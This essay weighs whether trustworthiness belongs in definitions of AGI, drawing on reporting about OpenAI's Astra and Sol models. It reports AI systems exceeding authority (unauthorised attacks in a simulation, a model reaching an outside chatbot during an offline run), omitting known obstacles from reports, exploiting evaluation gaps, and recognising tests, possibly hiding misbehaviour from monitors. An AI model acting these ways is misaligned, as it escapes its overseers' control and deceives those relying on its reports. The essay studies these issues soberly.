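According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said the new model was better at not giving up when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Persistence and restraint are both useful in an employee. A coordinator who can't open the accounts system should try the obvious alternatives before she gives up, but she shouldn't borrow a colleague's password. A test that rewards only finished work would favour a coordinator who borrows the password.

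The earlier model's score of 0% also calls for some caution, because a model that stays within its instructions in one test may not do so in another. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The two results don't contradict each other, since the tests used different situations.

### What has happened since

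OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company calls the new model its most capable for complex professional projects, such as building financial models.

Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI had paused the training in September because a model had reached an outside chatbot during a run that was supposed to be offline. That was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, so the pause and the shelved release were separate decisions.

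The reporting problem isn't fully solved in GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding that the model and its sister model Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which is presumably about this. An employee who writes that the supplier's figures are in the report, without mentioning that two regions never replied, has said nothing false, but her manager may sign a contract instead of delaying it.

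Independent tests of cheating were more encouraging. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the start-up Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to test whether models exploit gaps in an evaluation instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. So more capable models don't inevitably cheat often. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 30 tasks a day would cheat about once every four working days, although ordinary tasks probably offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

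A low rate is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. METR had made a similar point about Sol. It was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had evidently been able to catch it. It said that far less visible misbehaviour in a future model might mean the model had learned to avoid detection. A clean test record is therefore not enough to show that a system is trustworthy rather than merely trusted.

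### The dishonest expert

One argument for separating capability from trustworthiness is that we already do so when we judge people. An accountant who hides a fraud from auditors for ten years may understand accounting better than anyone else in the firm. We would call her dishonest and want her fired, but we wouldn't conclude that she lacked intelligence. By the same reasoning, a model that can write accurate reports doesn't lack that ability just because it sometimes writes misleading ones.

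Keeping trustworthiness out of the definition of AGI is also practical. If AGI had to be trustworthy by definition, someone worried about a system that could outwit most experts and ignored its instructions would need another name for it, and a company could truthfully say that AGI was safe without having made anything safer. METR concentrated on Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it thinks that limited capability currently does more to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI. For assessing that risk, a score that counts every cheating run as a failure could understate what the model can do.

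But some false reports come from a lack of ability. If Claudius couldn't distinguish an imagined meeting from a real one, it lacked an ability that any office worker needs, and changing its motives wouldn't have helped. An examiner could test which cause applies by giving a system the same task with and without a reason to mislead. A system that reports its failures accurately except when it will lose marks for them can evidently recognise a failure, but one that invents meetings when it has nothing to gain may lack that ability.

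### Reporting as part of the job

The opposing argument is that an employer pays for work that other people can act on. An audit is worth very little if nobody can believe the auditor's report, even if she examined every account. Other jobs depend less on reports, but a project manager who says that a late project is on time has failed at a central part of the work. Staying within limits matters for a similar reason. If an agent hires someone or commits the firm to a contract without permission, its employer may not be able to undo the damage by correcting a document.

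This argument doesn't require a perfectly honest or obedient worker. People exaggerate their progress and leave awkward facts out of their updates. They also go beyond their instructions for good reasons, such as when a receptionist finds a burst pipe and calls a plumber before she can reach her manager. Most firms want that kind of initiative. As with ordinary errors, the relevant comparison is with how often employees mislead their managers or exceed their authority, and how much harm results.

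A system also does less of the job if the user has to set every limit in advance. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers to tell the model which decisions need the user's input and to have it check before doing anything irreversible. A sensible employee would know most of this without being told.

The two positions fit different definitions of AGI.

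| Definition | Misleading reports | Going beyond instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part score | Invented facts lose points, but deliberate deception isn't a separate component | Not a separate component |
| ARC Prize's learning definition | Count only if the system can't learn to report accurately | Counts only if it can't learn to follow limits |
| OpenAI's Charter | Count if they make the work worse than a human's | Counts if it does, though the system may be highly autonomous |
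| Miessler's average knowledge worker | Count if they are worse than an average employee's | Counts if it is worse than an average employee's |

Under the first two definitions, the dishonest expert can still be an AGI. Miessler's definition best fits the opposing view, because his list of duties includes taking direction and sending updates to managers. A system that reliably produced good spreadsheets but was unreliable at both of those duties would be doing only part of the job, even if nobody had caught it.

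OpenAI's Charter is harder to classify. A model that ignores its limits is, if anything, too autonomous, but the Charter also requires it to outperform humans at the work. GPT-6.1 Astra might have finished more tasks than its predecessor and still have been worse at work where someone has to rely on its account of what it did. OpenAI hasn't published results that would let us compare it with a human on either point.
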